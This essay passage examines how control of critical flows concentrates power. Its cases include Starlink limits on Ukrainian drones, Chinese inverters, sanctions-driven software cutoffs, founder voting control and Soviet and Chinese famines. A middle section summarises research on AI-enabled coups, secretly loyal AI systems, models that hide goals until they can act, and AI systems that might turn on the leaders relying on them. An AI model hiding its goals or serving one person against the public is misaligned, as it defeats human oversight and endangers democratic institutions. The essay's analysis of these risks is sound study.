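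To protect Ukraine in this way, SpaceX had to be able to tell users apart and restrict some of them. In October somebody restricted Ukraine's own military terminals. On 14 October Ukrainian commanders reported that drones were losing their connections above about 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. The Russian attack drones that Ukraine most often shoots down fly at around 185 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that loses its link at 160 will struggle to catch one. The restriction did not require anyone to switch off a terminal, so it would not technically have broken a promise never to do so.

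Full service returned on 24 October, when Ukraine's defence minister reported stable connections above 250 miles (400 kilometres) an hour, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink*. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the restrictions, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how many got through because of the speed limit. On 12 November President Zelensky reported new restrictions along the whole front, but SpaceX denied having changed anything.

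Ukraine cannot quickly replace Starlink. The closest European alternative is OneWeb, which has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and cost up to $10,000. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026) says Ukraine would have to replace thousands of terminals, because SpaceX's cannot connect to another network. The European Union doesn't expect to launch the first satellites of its own system until 2029. Ukraine's one test satellite reached orbit on a SpaceX rocket, and OneWeb has booked a SpaceX rocket for its next 32 satellites.

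### Who ordered the limits?

More than seven weeks after the October restrictions began, the public does not know who ordered them. Musk says the American government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is a matter for the military and ultimately the president. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was SpaceX's.

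Anonymous officials also disagree about who made the decision. Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* and a Wall Street Journal investigation attribute the decision to Musk. Meduza's summary of the Journal's findings, *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026), adds that SpaceX contacted the White House during the uproar to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated. Some sources say Musk acted alone, and at least one says he had spoken to Trump first. One Republican senator suggested that it might have been a technical fault, but the threshold moved down and up again within two days, which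 makes a fault harder to believe.

The White House had a motive for the restriction on Ukraine's communications, because it wanted Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. It blamed those attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections, although experts attributed the prices mainly to the war with Iran. A shortage that began in the Strait of Hormuz may therefore have contributed to the restriction.

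Members of Congress from Silicon Valley argued in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or the president had cut an ally's military communications, and that both possibilities were alarming. Not knowing which happened is also harmful, because voters can punish a president and a government can sue a contractor only if they know who was responsible, and here each can blame the other.

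### Solar inverters in Europe

A solar panel produces direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid uses. Manufacturers commonly keep an internet connection to the inverters they have sold, to monitor performance and update software. One household's inverter has little effect on the grid, but a single company may be able to reach millions of inverters.

In 2025 the European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade association, estimated that Chinese-made inverters connected more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity, and that two companies, Huawei and Sungrow, could remotely control 168 gigawatts. A study by the consultancy DNV for another trade association, SolarPower Europe, concluded that compromising 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could significantly affect the European grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over that amount.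 The main European grid keeps enough fast reserves to survive the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

The two companies' figure is 56 times that reserve, but the comparison exaggerates the danger. Solar capacity is what panels could produce in ideal conditions, and they produce nothing at night and little on a dark winter afternoon. Many inverters are also offline or behind an operator's own controls. The Council represents European manufacturers, who would gain if governments excluded Chinese ones. Still, if only a tenth of the 168 gigawatts were reachable and generating at a given moment, it would be more than five times the reserve.

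Spain and Portugal lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within seconds on 28 April 2025. Investigators found no sign of a cyber-attack and traced the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltage. Tens of millions of people lost electricity and several died, but most of the power was back by the next morning. An outage lasting weeks would be far more dangerous, but it would probably require damaged equipment or repeated interference.

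An inverter maker that deliberately caused a blackout would probably never sell another inverter in Europe, so the company itself has little reason to do it. But commercial motives can still lead to smaller remote shutdowns. In November 2024, some owners in the United States found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working. The shutdown became part of a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sold Deye's products.

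European governments worry more that a state could order a manufacturer to act, since Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law to block remote access from China to solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. That threshold leaves out ordinary rooftop systems, which together make up a large share of Europe's solar capacity. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed rules that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk in 18 critical sectors, including electricity supply.

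### When a firm's switch becomes a state's

Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process about 400,000 barrels a day. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara. A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and employees lost access to their email and work files. Nayara said it had fully paid for its licences. It moved its email to an Indian provider and petitioned the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services at the end of the month.

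Europe had no authority over an Indian refinery, and India had not joined the sanctions. But Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe, so European sanctions could affect Nayara through an American company. This is an example of Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect in office software. The case also shows the effect's limits, since the refinery kept running and Nayara got its service back within about ten days.

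In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court, which leaves it unclear what happened to Khan's own account. The court was no longer willing to depend on Microsoft, and later decided to replace the company's office software with a German alternative.

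In both cases the government could work through a company that already had the customer's data and had more to lose by disobeying the government than by disappointing the customer, so the government did not need to build or seize anything.

### Who can overrule a founder?

When one person can give the order, the checks inside the company matter as much as those outside it. In an ordinary public company, shareholders elect a board and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Many technology companies weaken this arrangement by giving founders shares with ten votes each, while everyone else's carry one. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and nobody else has any, the founder's share of the votes is:

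V = 10f / (1 + 9f)

If one person's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, that person has a majority of the votes after buying or keeping more than one eleventh of the company, about 9%. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares, close to the 60% that this ratio would give him. Filings from before SpaceX's merger with xAI show Elon Musk with about 79% of the votes at SpaceX and about 42% of the equity.

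In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which had already taken over the social network X. Musk now has the decisive vote over rockets that launch other countries' satellites, the largest satellite network, some of the largest AI data centres and a major channel of public debate. A user of one of these services has reason to worry that a dispute over another could affect it. SpaceX has so far launched competitors' satellites and rented computing power to rival AI developers. Doing so is good business, but no outside shareholder could make it continue.

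Anthropic has tried to divide this kind of power. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk …* (October 2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Through a separate company, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in that separate company stays below three for 90 days.

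The trust lets people without a direct financial stake replace the board, and through it the chief executive, against the founders' wishes. Musk faces no such check at SpaceX. But the trust's powers can change by amendment, and nobody yet knows whether the trustees would stand up to the founders in a crisis. Public shareholders have almost no control under either arrangement.

OpenAI's experience is a warning against relying on formal powers. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had more power than the board, but they used it to restore the leader. Reuters reported that at SpaceX in 2022, the order shocked some employees but the staff still carried it out.

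| | Elected head of state | Chief executive under an independent board | Founder with most of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them | Voters and, in serious cases, the legislature | The board, at short notice | In practice nobody, unless a court intervenes |
| Who can obstruct an order | Courts, the legislature through the budget, officials who refuse | The board, courts, staff who refuse | Courts, staff who refuse |
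| Who can demand reasons | The legislature, courts and the press | The board and regulators | Regulators and courts, on limited questions |
| What say foreign users have | None | None, beyond their contracts | None, beyond their contracts |

A head of state faces the most checks, though many of them work slowly. An independent board could in principle stop a harmful order within hours, if somebody told it in time. But all these checks protect the country's own citizens or the firm's shareholders, and a Ukrainian drone crew belongs to neither group. In Pettit's terms, an American president who answers to American voters can still have arbitrary power over Ukrainians.

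### Are firms weaker than they look?

A company has no army or police, and it needs licences, courts and paying customers. Governments can tax it, fine it, ban its exports or arrest its owner. Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them in a speech. Ma largely disappeared from public view and later gave up control of the company. On this argument, a firm or person who controls a critical flow keeps that power only as long as the government allows it.

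Relations between SpaceX and the American government partly support this, since governments can hurt the company without matching its satellites. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts in 2025, when Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened in response to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then backed down. In November 2026 Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, warned that Congress could restrict money for systems SpaceX develops.

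But the government would also hurt itself, because the armed forces rely on the capabilities that such a restriction would disrupt, as Mollman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. Himes wrote that his committee's staff had asked SpaceX for a briefing several times and received no substantive response. Congress may also need months to compel the company through budget conditions, whereas a speed limit can ground an interceptor the same night.

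States seem to be stronger than firms in a long contest, at least when the government is united and willing to accept the losses. That strength protects the government from the firm, but it protects the firm's users much less, because a government that can forbid a company to cut somebody off can usually also order it to cut them off.

Representative Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, thinks only the president should have such a switch. He said in December that Congress would debate whether the Pentagon should have its own satellite system, according to *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). Such a system would free the American armed forces from Musk's decisions, but Ukraine would still need the president's permission to use it.

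## Using a flow to rule without others' cooperation

Control over a flow becomes more dangerous if the holder can use it to do without other people's cooperation. If Musk did order the 2022 Starlink outage in Ukraine, he needed staff to carry it out, and any of them could have refused. Heads of state depend on far more people, including soldiers, tax officials and the workers who keep the electricity on.

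### The power to refuse

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall if they stopped serving him. The modern argument also starts from a ruler's dependence on other people, such as soldiers, officials and workers. If enough of them refuse, the ruler's orders are not carried out. Anything that does their work, or lets the ruler pay them so well that they never refuse, therefore removes a limit on what the ruler can do.

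In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. Kapp gave up after four days, although his soldiers had met almost no armed resistance.

Refusal often fails, because a ruler can find other people who will obey. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent in other units, which killed at least several hundred people.

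The number who must refuse depends on how much work can go on without them. Suppose a government stays in control as long as a fraction m of its normal work gets done. Machines do a fraction a of the work, and a fraction r of the people who do the rest refuse. The work that still gets done is 1 − r(1 − a), so the refusal brings down the government only if:

r > (1 − m) / (1 − a)

If a government needs 60% of its normal work done to survive and machines do none of it, the government falls when more than 40% of its people refuse to work. If machines do 30% of the normal work, more than 57% have to refuse. Once machines do 60%, the government survives even if everyone refuses, so the ruler doesn't need to replace all of them.

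The formula treats all work as interchangeable, which is unrealistic. Kapp had enough soldiers but lacked bankers and power-station workers. A government that automated its offices but not its power stations could still fall to a strike by electricians.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal gave workers this power over whole countries and helped them win political rights. Before coal, people drew their energy from crops, wood, wind and water across the countryside, and no group of workers could cut it off. By 1900, industrial countries ran on coal that came from a few regions and reached cities through a few railways and ports. The many miners, railway workers and dockers at these chokepoints could together "slow, disrupt or cut off" the supply.

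Miners were also hard to supervise. Two men usually worked an underground chamber on their own and decided where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at roughly two to three times the average rate for all industries. In Germany, coal strikes in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms. In March 1890, about 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales.

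Oil needs fewer workers than coal, and most of them work above ground where managers can watch them. The Progressive Economics Forum's *Technology and Democracy (continued)* (2019) summarises the rest of Mitchell's argument: the American government encouraged the move from coal to oil partly to weaken workers, and pipelines and tankers tended to remove the points where they had power. If dockers strike at one port, a tanker can sail to another.

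Britain's coal strike of 1984–85 fits this account. The government withstood it with stocks and substitution, the same measures that protect a country against a foreign supplier. It had stockpiled coal at power stations beforehand, and the stations burned much more oil during the strike. The electricity supply continued, and the miners went back to work after a year without winning their demands.

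A study of mass protest movements from 1900 to 2006, described by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, found that movements dominated by industrial workers were the most successful at bringing about democracy. This supports the view that workers' refusal to cooperate matters, but it is weaker evidence about coal, because industrial workers include people in car factories and textile mills.

Iran is the main counter-example on oil. *Linkages of oil and politics*, a history of the oil strikes during the 1978–79 revolution, argues that the scale of the strikes undermines the claim that oil's physical characteristics prevent workers from organising. Production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million within weeks, and the shah left Iran in January 1979.

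Coal also has a counter-example in China, which mines about half of the world's supply and bans independent trade unions. Mitchell doesn't claim that a fuel determines a country's politics, so neither case refutes him outright. But they narrow his claim to the less surprising one that a flow gives power to the people who keep it moving if they can organise and are hard to bypass.

### Paying for obedience

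A ruler can also use oil money to pay people who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it is funded largely by payments from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than by taxes on its own people. Such a government can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and subsidies, and spend heavily on its security forces.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He predicted each state's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale from its circumstances five years earlier, including its fuel exports, other mineral exports, income, religion and previous score. Each additional percentage point of the economy that came from fuel exports lowered the predicted score by about 0.035 points. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, that adds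 up to about 1.5 points.

An oil discovery also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Take a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, or $500 a person. Oil then makes up about 22.5% of its economy. Ross's estimates imply:

change in score = −0.0346 × 22.5 + 0.922 × ln(2,220 / 1,720) ≈ −0.78 + 0.24 = −0.54

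If the average income had been $8,000, the same discovery would have lowered the democracy score by only 0.16 points. This fits Norway and Britain, where large oil discoveries did no obvious harm to democracy. Exports of food and other farm products had no negative effect of this kind, perhaps because the income goes to many private producers rather than to the state.

Ross found only limited evidence about how oil has this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Accounting for military spending reduced it by 6%, and oil exporters did not have unusually large armies. Most of the effect remained unexplained, so the study is stronger evidence that oil is associated with autocracy than that rulers use oil money to buy obedience.

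It also compares countries that differ in many other ways. Treating the Arabian Peninsula as a special case cut the estimated effect by about 60%. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil or minerals. They found no systematic tendency. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states individually and concluded that only eight might have suffered politically from their resources.

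*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them, and the money began to reach rulers directly. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with more than $500 of oil income per person.

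Andersen and Ross also criticised how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 states. Many of these states became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period, so the gains don't show that oil helped.

Ross was partly defending his own earlier finding, and splitting history into two periods makes it easier to find a pattern in one of them. The split is still reasonable, because it has a historical explanation and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990, even when each country is compared only with itself. A harder problem is that many countries without much oil, in Eastern Europe and elsewhere, became democratic around the end of the Cold War for reasons that had little to do with oil.

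In a later review, Ross (2015) described the evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer as robust. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found apparent evidence that oil harms democracy when they did not account for countries' earlier institutions. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson report that scholars still don't agree on whether a general political resource curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts, according to Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels*.

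The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, the effect also depends on who controls the oil income, since oil began to help autocrats once that control had moved from foreign companies to the state.

### From paying people to replacing them

A ruler who can pay soldiers still needs them to obey. The shah of Iran lost power despite large oil revenues and an army of some 400,000. Soldiers deserted in growing numbers, and in February 1979 his commanders declared the army neutral.

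AI might remove the need for others' cooperation. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and cyber-attack, and that can control robots. In April 2025 they thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

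Their main concern for the cooperation argument is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president could replace officials with AI systems that put presidential instructions first and only minimally check whether they are legal. In the army, developers might train robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling what happens when the two conflict. A wish for efficiency or a crisis with a rival country could be enough to get the robots deployed, even if the leader had no plan for a coup at the time.

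An institution's AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, and a new government would inherit those systems. Forethought thinks this threat is most likely to come from senior people at AI companies, and notes that researchers have already built experimental models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

Exclusive access to the strongest systems would help a small group in other ways. The group could get better strategic advice than its opponents, or break into military machines that others had deployed. Hidden loyalties would also be harder to detect, because outsiders would have only weaker systems to look for them with.

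None of these routes requires control of a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, where soldiers mostly stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Machines that follow one person's orders would not provide this protection against a coup.

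A leader could also use AI to weaken a democracy gradually. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, an administration could check every opponent's tax returns and building permits for violations while ignoring those of its supporters. Officials sometimes block such orders by delaying them, leaking them or resigning, but a loyal AI system would not.

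### How much labour a share of compute can supply

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 people. A copy of an AI model running day and night works about 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so about 22,000 copies would match the Stasi's working hours. Running them would take between 1% and 6% of a one-gigawatt data centre, based on the estimates given earlier for a leading model.

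This comparison covers only hours. Software can read letters, listen to calls and write reports, but it can't search a flat or arrest anyone. The comparison also leaves out the 170,000 or more informers who helped the Stasi, although phones and cameras now collect much of what informers once reported.

A similar calculation shows what a share of compute means for an entire country. Suppose the country has W human workers in jobs that AI could do, and enough compute to run N copies of a model. Each copy works 4.2 times as many hours as a person and achieves a fraction q as much per hour. A holder with a share k of the compute then has this share of all the labour:

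share of labour = k × 4.2qN / (W + 4.2qN)

For a country with 50 million such workers and a holder with a quarter of the compute, the results are:

| Copies | Output per hour, compared with a person | AI labour, in full-time workers | Holder's share of all labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10% | 8.4 million | 3.6% |
| 20 million | 100% | 84 million | 16% |
| 200 million | 100% | 840 million | 24% |

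The holder's share of compute stays the same, but its share of labour rises towards 25% as AI does more of the work. Even in the first row, the holder directs the equivalent of 2.1 million workers, about the size of the American federal government's civilian workforce. A firm with 2.1 million employees has to persuade them to take part in a project, and some of them would talk to journalists. The holder of the compute needs only a few people to instruct the models, provided the models obey.

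That last condition matters because developers can train models to refuse illegal orders. The calculation also assumes that the holder, not its customers, decides what the chips do.

### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the theory of the rentier state to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people largely because people's work produces taxes and profits. A government that depends on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI does most of the work, the government's income will come from the machines' owners, and that reason will disappear. Ordinary people would also lose the power to strike.

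Forethought similarly argues that if a government can raise enormous sums by taxing AI companies, its leaders have less economic reason to ensure that citizens prosper, and citizens have less power to resist a leader who dismantles the limits on his office.

The United States is still far from being a rentier state like Kuwait. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than 80% of federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from wages. To become a rentier state, the country would have to lose most of its wage income and make up the lost revenue by taxing a few companies.

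Drago and Laine don't think the curse is inevitable, and cite Norway as a country whose institutions protected it from the effects of oil wealth. Ross's estimates suggest that a windfall does less damage in a rich country. By analogy, AI income should worry citizens of existing autocracies more than those of rich democracies.

But the analogy may be too reassuring. Oil gave Norway's leaders money but no replacement for the country's judges, police officers and soldiers, who continued to enforce the constitution and could have refused an order to break it. AI could provide both the income and the replacements, and no past resource boom can show what would happen then.

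Pensioners are a test of the economic argument, since they do little paid work and cannot strike. Democracies still spend large amounts on them because they vote. This suggests that people can keep their political power after they stop being economically useful. It also suggests the greater danger is losing the officials and soldiers who enforce election results, because voting does not protect pensioners from a government that ignores the outcome.

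Companies also need customers. Foreign buyers pay for a rentier state's oil, so its ruler can be rich while the population is poor. AI companies sell mostly to businesses that serve ordinary people, and those businesses would suffer if wages collapsed. AI companies therefore have some interest in the public's prosperity, but that interest would weaken if governments or other highly automated firms became their main customers.

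### Could a ruler really do without people?

No government has yet shown that AI can run a ministry or an army without people. As of late 2026, AI agents can often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they already work in large numbers. But running an institution also requires handling unclear orders, uncooperative people and physical equipment. Ukraine's interceptor drones, for example, still seemed to need Starlink connections in October to work reliably.

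Forethought accepts that the risks it describes depend on AI systems much more capable than those of 2025. The number of copies of a model that can be run is no longer the main obstacle. Forethought predicted that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, and Epoch AI already estimates tens of millions or more for leading models. It is still uncertain how well those copies can do the work that rulers need, and this is likely to vary by task. Sorting intercepted messages is much closer to what agents can do now than controlling a hostile crowd.

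An institution may also stop working if people refuse to do the few tasks that machines cannot do. If an army needs human mechanics, they could stop it by refusing to work, even if they are only 5% of its staff. But the ruler would have to win over only that 5%, and could pay them very well. Partial automation might therefore be dangerous before full automation is possible.

A second difficulty for an aspiring dictator is that rivals have AI too. At the end of 2025, the largest user of compute, OpenAI, had about 11% to 14% of the running total, and several competitors had models of similar quality. Opponents could use these models to detect a plot or defend themselves against cyber-attacks. Forethought agrees that the risk is significantly higher if one project is far ahead, and argues that a small lead could quickly become a large one once AI speeds up AI research.

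That reply depends on a forecast, but Forethought also thinks the risk would be serious even if several companies were equally capable. A president who fills the police and the army with loyal machines doesn't need a better model than everyone else's. Weapons, prisons and legal authority already give the president an advantage that a rival company cannot match with software. Competition between companies seems a better safeguard against a chief executive than against a head of state, unless the companies can refuse to supply the government.

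Leaders would also have to trust the machines. Rulers have faced this problem before when they wanted soldiers with no reason to side with the population. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from distant regions and trained them as an elite force, the Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power. An AI system might similarly act against the leader who relies on it, or serve the company that built it, and a leader with little technical knowledge could not easily discover this beforehand.

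This should deter a careful leader. Forethought replies that someone might attempt a coup anyway, using systems that only appear loyal, and that the coup might succeed before the systems took power themselves. The lack of trust would then protect neither the leader nor the public. It is a safeguard only if leaders know about the danger and care more about it than about the chance to rule, and sultans kept buying Mamluks for centuries despite a similar danger.

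Obtaining physical force is probably the greatest obstacle. A coup needs people or machines to occupy buildings and arrest people, and a large data centre can do neither. Forethought acknowledges that building a private army today takes many people and a long time, so others would notice. It argues that AI could change this by designing weapons and running automated factories, and cites a rough estimate that mass production could cut the operating cost of humanoid robots from $18 an hour to less than $1. A company with a large fleet of general-purpose robots might then be able to convert them to military use quickly.

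But someone would first have to build those factories and get steel, magnets, chips and electricity from many suppliers. A head of state has an easier route, because the army already exists and the government can openly order robots for it. The danger in that case comes from who the robots obey, and the public may have years to debate that while the army buys them.

The factories and data centres would still depend on energy, so a much smaller number of workers would keep the power that Mitchell attributes to coal miners. Britain had about 1.2 million coal miners in 1920, whereas a gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre needs a small team of operators and technicians. That team could halt more than a million copies of a model within minutes by stopping the turbines. But a ruler could have them all watched, pay them generously and keep trained replacements nearby.

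## Whether concentrated control leads to catastrophe

A ruler who can watch and replace a few power-station technicians faces one limit fewer. That doesn't mean he will cause a disaster, and many people have held dangerous power for decades without causing one. An argument that leads from concentrated control to catastrophe needs four premises:

1. Some flows give whoever controls them enough capacity to cause a catastrophe.
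2. Control can rest with so few people that they need nobody else's consent.
3. Some such holder will at some time use the flow harmfully, through malice, error or escalation.
4. Others could not stop or reverse the harm in time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step in a chain of this kind does not support the whole chain. The premises also overlap, because the people whose consent a holder needs are often the people best placed to stop the harm. A holder who can ignore them is therefore probably harder to stop as well. Guessing four separate probabilities and multiplying them leaves out this connection.

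The strongest historical evidence concerns food. In the twentieth century the Soviet and Chinese governments each took almost complete control of their country's grain, and millions of people starved.

### China, 1959–61

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine, most of them in the countryside. By the late 1950s the government had abolished private farming and grain markets, banned private stores of grain, and stopped peasants from moving away. Villagers ate in communal kitchens. Each autumn the state took part of the harvest to feed the cities, pay for industrial imports and fill its reserves.

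China's 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the one before. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat. They found that rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state took its share, and needed 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth, or 804 for bare survival (assuming 900 for an adult man). The survival figure looks too low, since men in a wartime experiment in Minnesota lost roughly a quarter of their weight in six months on about 1,570 calories a day. But the rural average was above even the higher benchmark, so the famine deaths must have come largely from unequal distribution.

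To find out who went short of food, the researchers compared death rates in 19 provinces that held 77% of the population. For counties, they used the 1990 census, where a small number of survivors born in a given year points to a severe famine. They also estimated food production from weather, land and population, because officials had exaggerated harvests at the time. Provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years.

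That is the reverse of what happens when markets distribute food, and Meng and colleagues explain it by the way the state collected grain. Planners set each region's delivery in advance, from harvest figures that were often two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The government expects one harvest in five to be 20% smaller than normal, and fixes deliveries so that all three places will eat equally well on average:

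| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed delivery | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest comes to 336 tons, more than the 300 needed to feed everyone. Region A grew the most, but its people still go hungry, while the city has a third more than it needs. A government that adjusted deliveries after the harvest could have fed everyone.

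Meng and colleagues then estimated how many people would have died if no province's harvest had fallen short of the planners' projection. By this method, rigid procurement accounts for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths, depending on which other factors the calculation includes. They call the estimate crude, and it cannot separate the effect of taking too much grain from the effect of sending relief too late. Another study they cite attributes about 16% of the deaths to the radicalism of provincial leaders. Much of the remainder probably also resulted from government policy, such as moving farm workers into industry, so the state may be responsible for more than 43% of the deaths.

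### Ukraine, 1932–33

About seven million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, some 40% of them in Ukraine. Historians have long disagreed about whether the government singled out Ukrainians, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve them. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, investigated the question using Soviet archival data on deaths, harvests and grain collection in 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, and on deaths in smaller districts in 1928 and 1933.

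Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932, and the state took 4.2 million. That left rural people with about half a kilogram each per day, less than the estimated need of 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken only enough to feed Ukraine's own cities, everyone in the republic would have had about 0.79 kilograms a day. The other republics grew enough to feed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

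The archives do not record deaths by ethnicity, so Markevich and colleagues compared places with larger and smaller Ukrainian populations. A province populated entirely by Ukrainians would have lost 51 more people per thousand than one with no Ukrainians but the same grain-growing conditions and level of urbanisation. The size of the harvest did not predict deaths. The ethnic pattern also appears outside Ukraine, but not in the Russian famine of 1892, which makes it harder to explain by a lasting feature of Ukrainian villages.

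If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, there would have been an estimated 92% fewer famine deaths in Ukraine and 77% fewer across the three republics. Grain collection explains about half of the difference in death rates. At the same level of production, the share of grain the state took was 18 percentage points larger in a wholly Ukrainian province than in one without Ukrainians.

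Conclusions about a group based on where it lives can be wrong, though the Ukrainian share of the rural population did fall after the famine. The model also covers only about 2.3 million famine deaths, far fewer than most estimates, perhaps because officials did not register many deaths.

The evidence on intent is mixed. The plan published in 1928 already left Ukrainian areas with less grain than others, but nobody would have starved if harvests had matched the planners' expectations. Markevich and colleagues conclude that the regime was culpable either way, and that the open question is when it decided to let Ukrainians die.

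### Can energy or compute kill on this scale?

People need food directly, and no other supply can replace it. Losing fuel or electricity mostly kills people indirectly, by stopping pumps, farms and hospitals, as with the hunger that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Estimates of the damage from a very long power cut rest on little evidence. At a congressional hearing in 2008, the chairman of an American commission on electromagnetic attacks accepted as roughly right a claim that 90% of Americans could die within a year of losing the grid, a figure that came from a novel. No modern country has lost its electricity for that long, so there is no data to check the figure against.

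The closest recent case is Tigray, a region of about six million people in northern Ethiopia. When war broke out there in November 2020, the federal government cut off electricity, telephones and banking for most of the next two years, and restricted deliveries of food and fuel. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that several hundred thousand civilians died from violence, hunger and lack of medical care, though estimates vary widely. The power cut made everything else worse, but it would probably have killed far fewer people if food and medicine had kept arriving.

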